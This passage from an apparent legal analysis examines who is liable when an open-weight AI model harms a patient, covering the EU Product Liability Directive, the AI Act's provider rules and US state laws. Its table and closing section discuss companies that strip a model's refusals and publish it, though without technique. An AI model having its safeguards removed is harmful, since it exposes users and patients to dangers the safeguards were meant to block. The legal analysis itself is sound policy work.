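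The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. When a company builds such software into its product, the company, not the software's author, is liable for defects in it. A university that published a model for research would probably be exempt. It is harder to predict whether the exemption would cover Z.ai, which gives away the weights of GLM-5.3 and sells subscriptions to the same model. The exemption partly addresses the worry that liability will discourage open releases, but not for the companies that make the strongest models.

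Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. They can escape liability by showing that the defect lay in a part the modification did not affect. For example, someone who fitted a refrigerator to a van could show that this did not affect the brakes, which later failed. Fine-tuning may change weights throughout a model, so someone who fine-tunes one may be unable to point to an unaffected part in the same way.

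The best available evidence would be a comparison of the two versions. If the original recommended the double dose as often as the modified one, the defect probably existed before the modification. A start-up that fine-tunes models for others therefore has good reason to keep exact copies of both versions.

The directive also reduces companies' information advantage over the people they injure. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely but the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. These rules answer much of Williams and colleagues' objection to relying on the courts, but only in the EU. A patient in California would still depend on ordinary American tort law, because only the state's attorney general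 can seek SB 53's civil penalties.

### What a first case would clarify

The table shows how the main rules apply to the developer of an open-weight model, the hospital firm, and a company that removes the model's refusals and publishes the result for free.

| Rule | Original developer | Hospital firm | Company that strips the refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules for models | Responsible, with fewer duties if the open-source exemption applies | Not responsible, as it trains far too little | Not responsible on the one-third test, but arguable if it changes systemic risk |
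| AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Must agree to help the system's provider | Responsible if the tool is high-risk | Not responsible unless it supplies a high-risk system |
| Product Liability Directive | Possibly responsible, if the release is commercial | Responsible for its whole product | Possibly responsible, if the release is commercial |
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Responsible if large enough | Not responsible | Probably not responsible, unless it is very large |

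If the injured patient sued both the firm and the developer in an EU country, the court would have to decide whether a file of weights is software or mere information, because the directive covers software but not information. The developer could argue that the weights are only information until somebody runs them. The court would also have to decide whether giving the weights away was a commercial activity, and whether the developer had agreed in its licence to let companies build the model into their products.

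If the developer had warned in the model card that the model confused pounds and kilograms when calculating children's doses, it could also blame the firm for using the model for doses anyway. If a court accepted that argument, developers would have a strong reason to publish the faults they know about. They might also try to protect themselves with long lists of vague warnings, unless the court gave credit only for specific ones.

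Suppose the company that strips refusals modified a model with systemic risk, using a tiny fraction of the original computation, and the Commission fined the company for failing to carry out a provider's duties. The Court of Justice would have to decide whether a modification's size or its effect determines who is a provider. If effect is the test, the Commission could already act against companies that publish dangerous versions of powerful models, at least when it can identify them. If size is the test, legislators would have to write a separate rule for people who knowingly remove safeguards, much like the one Williams and colleagues propose.
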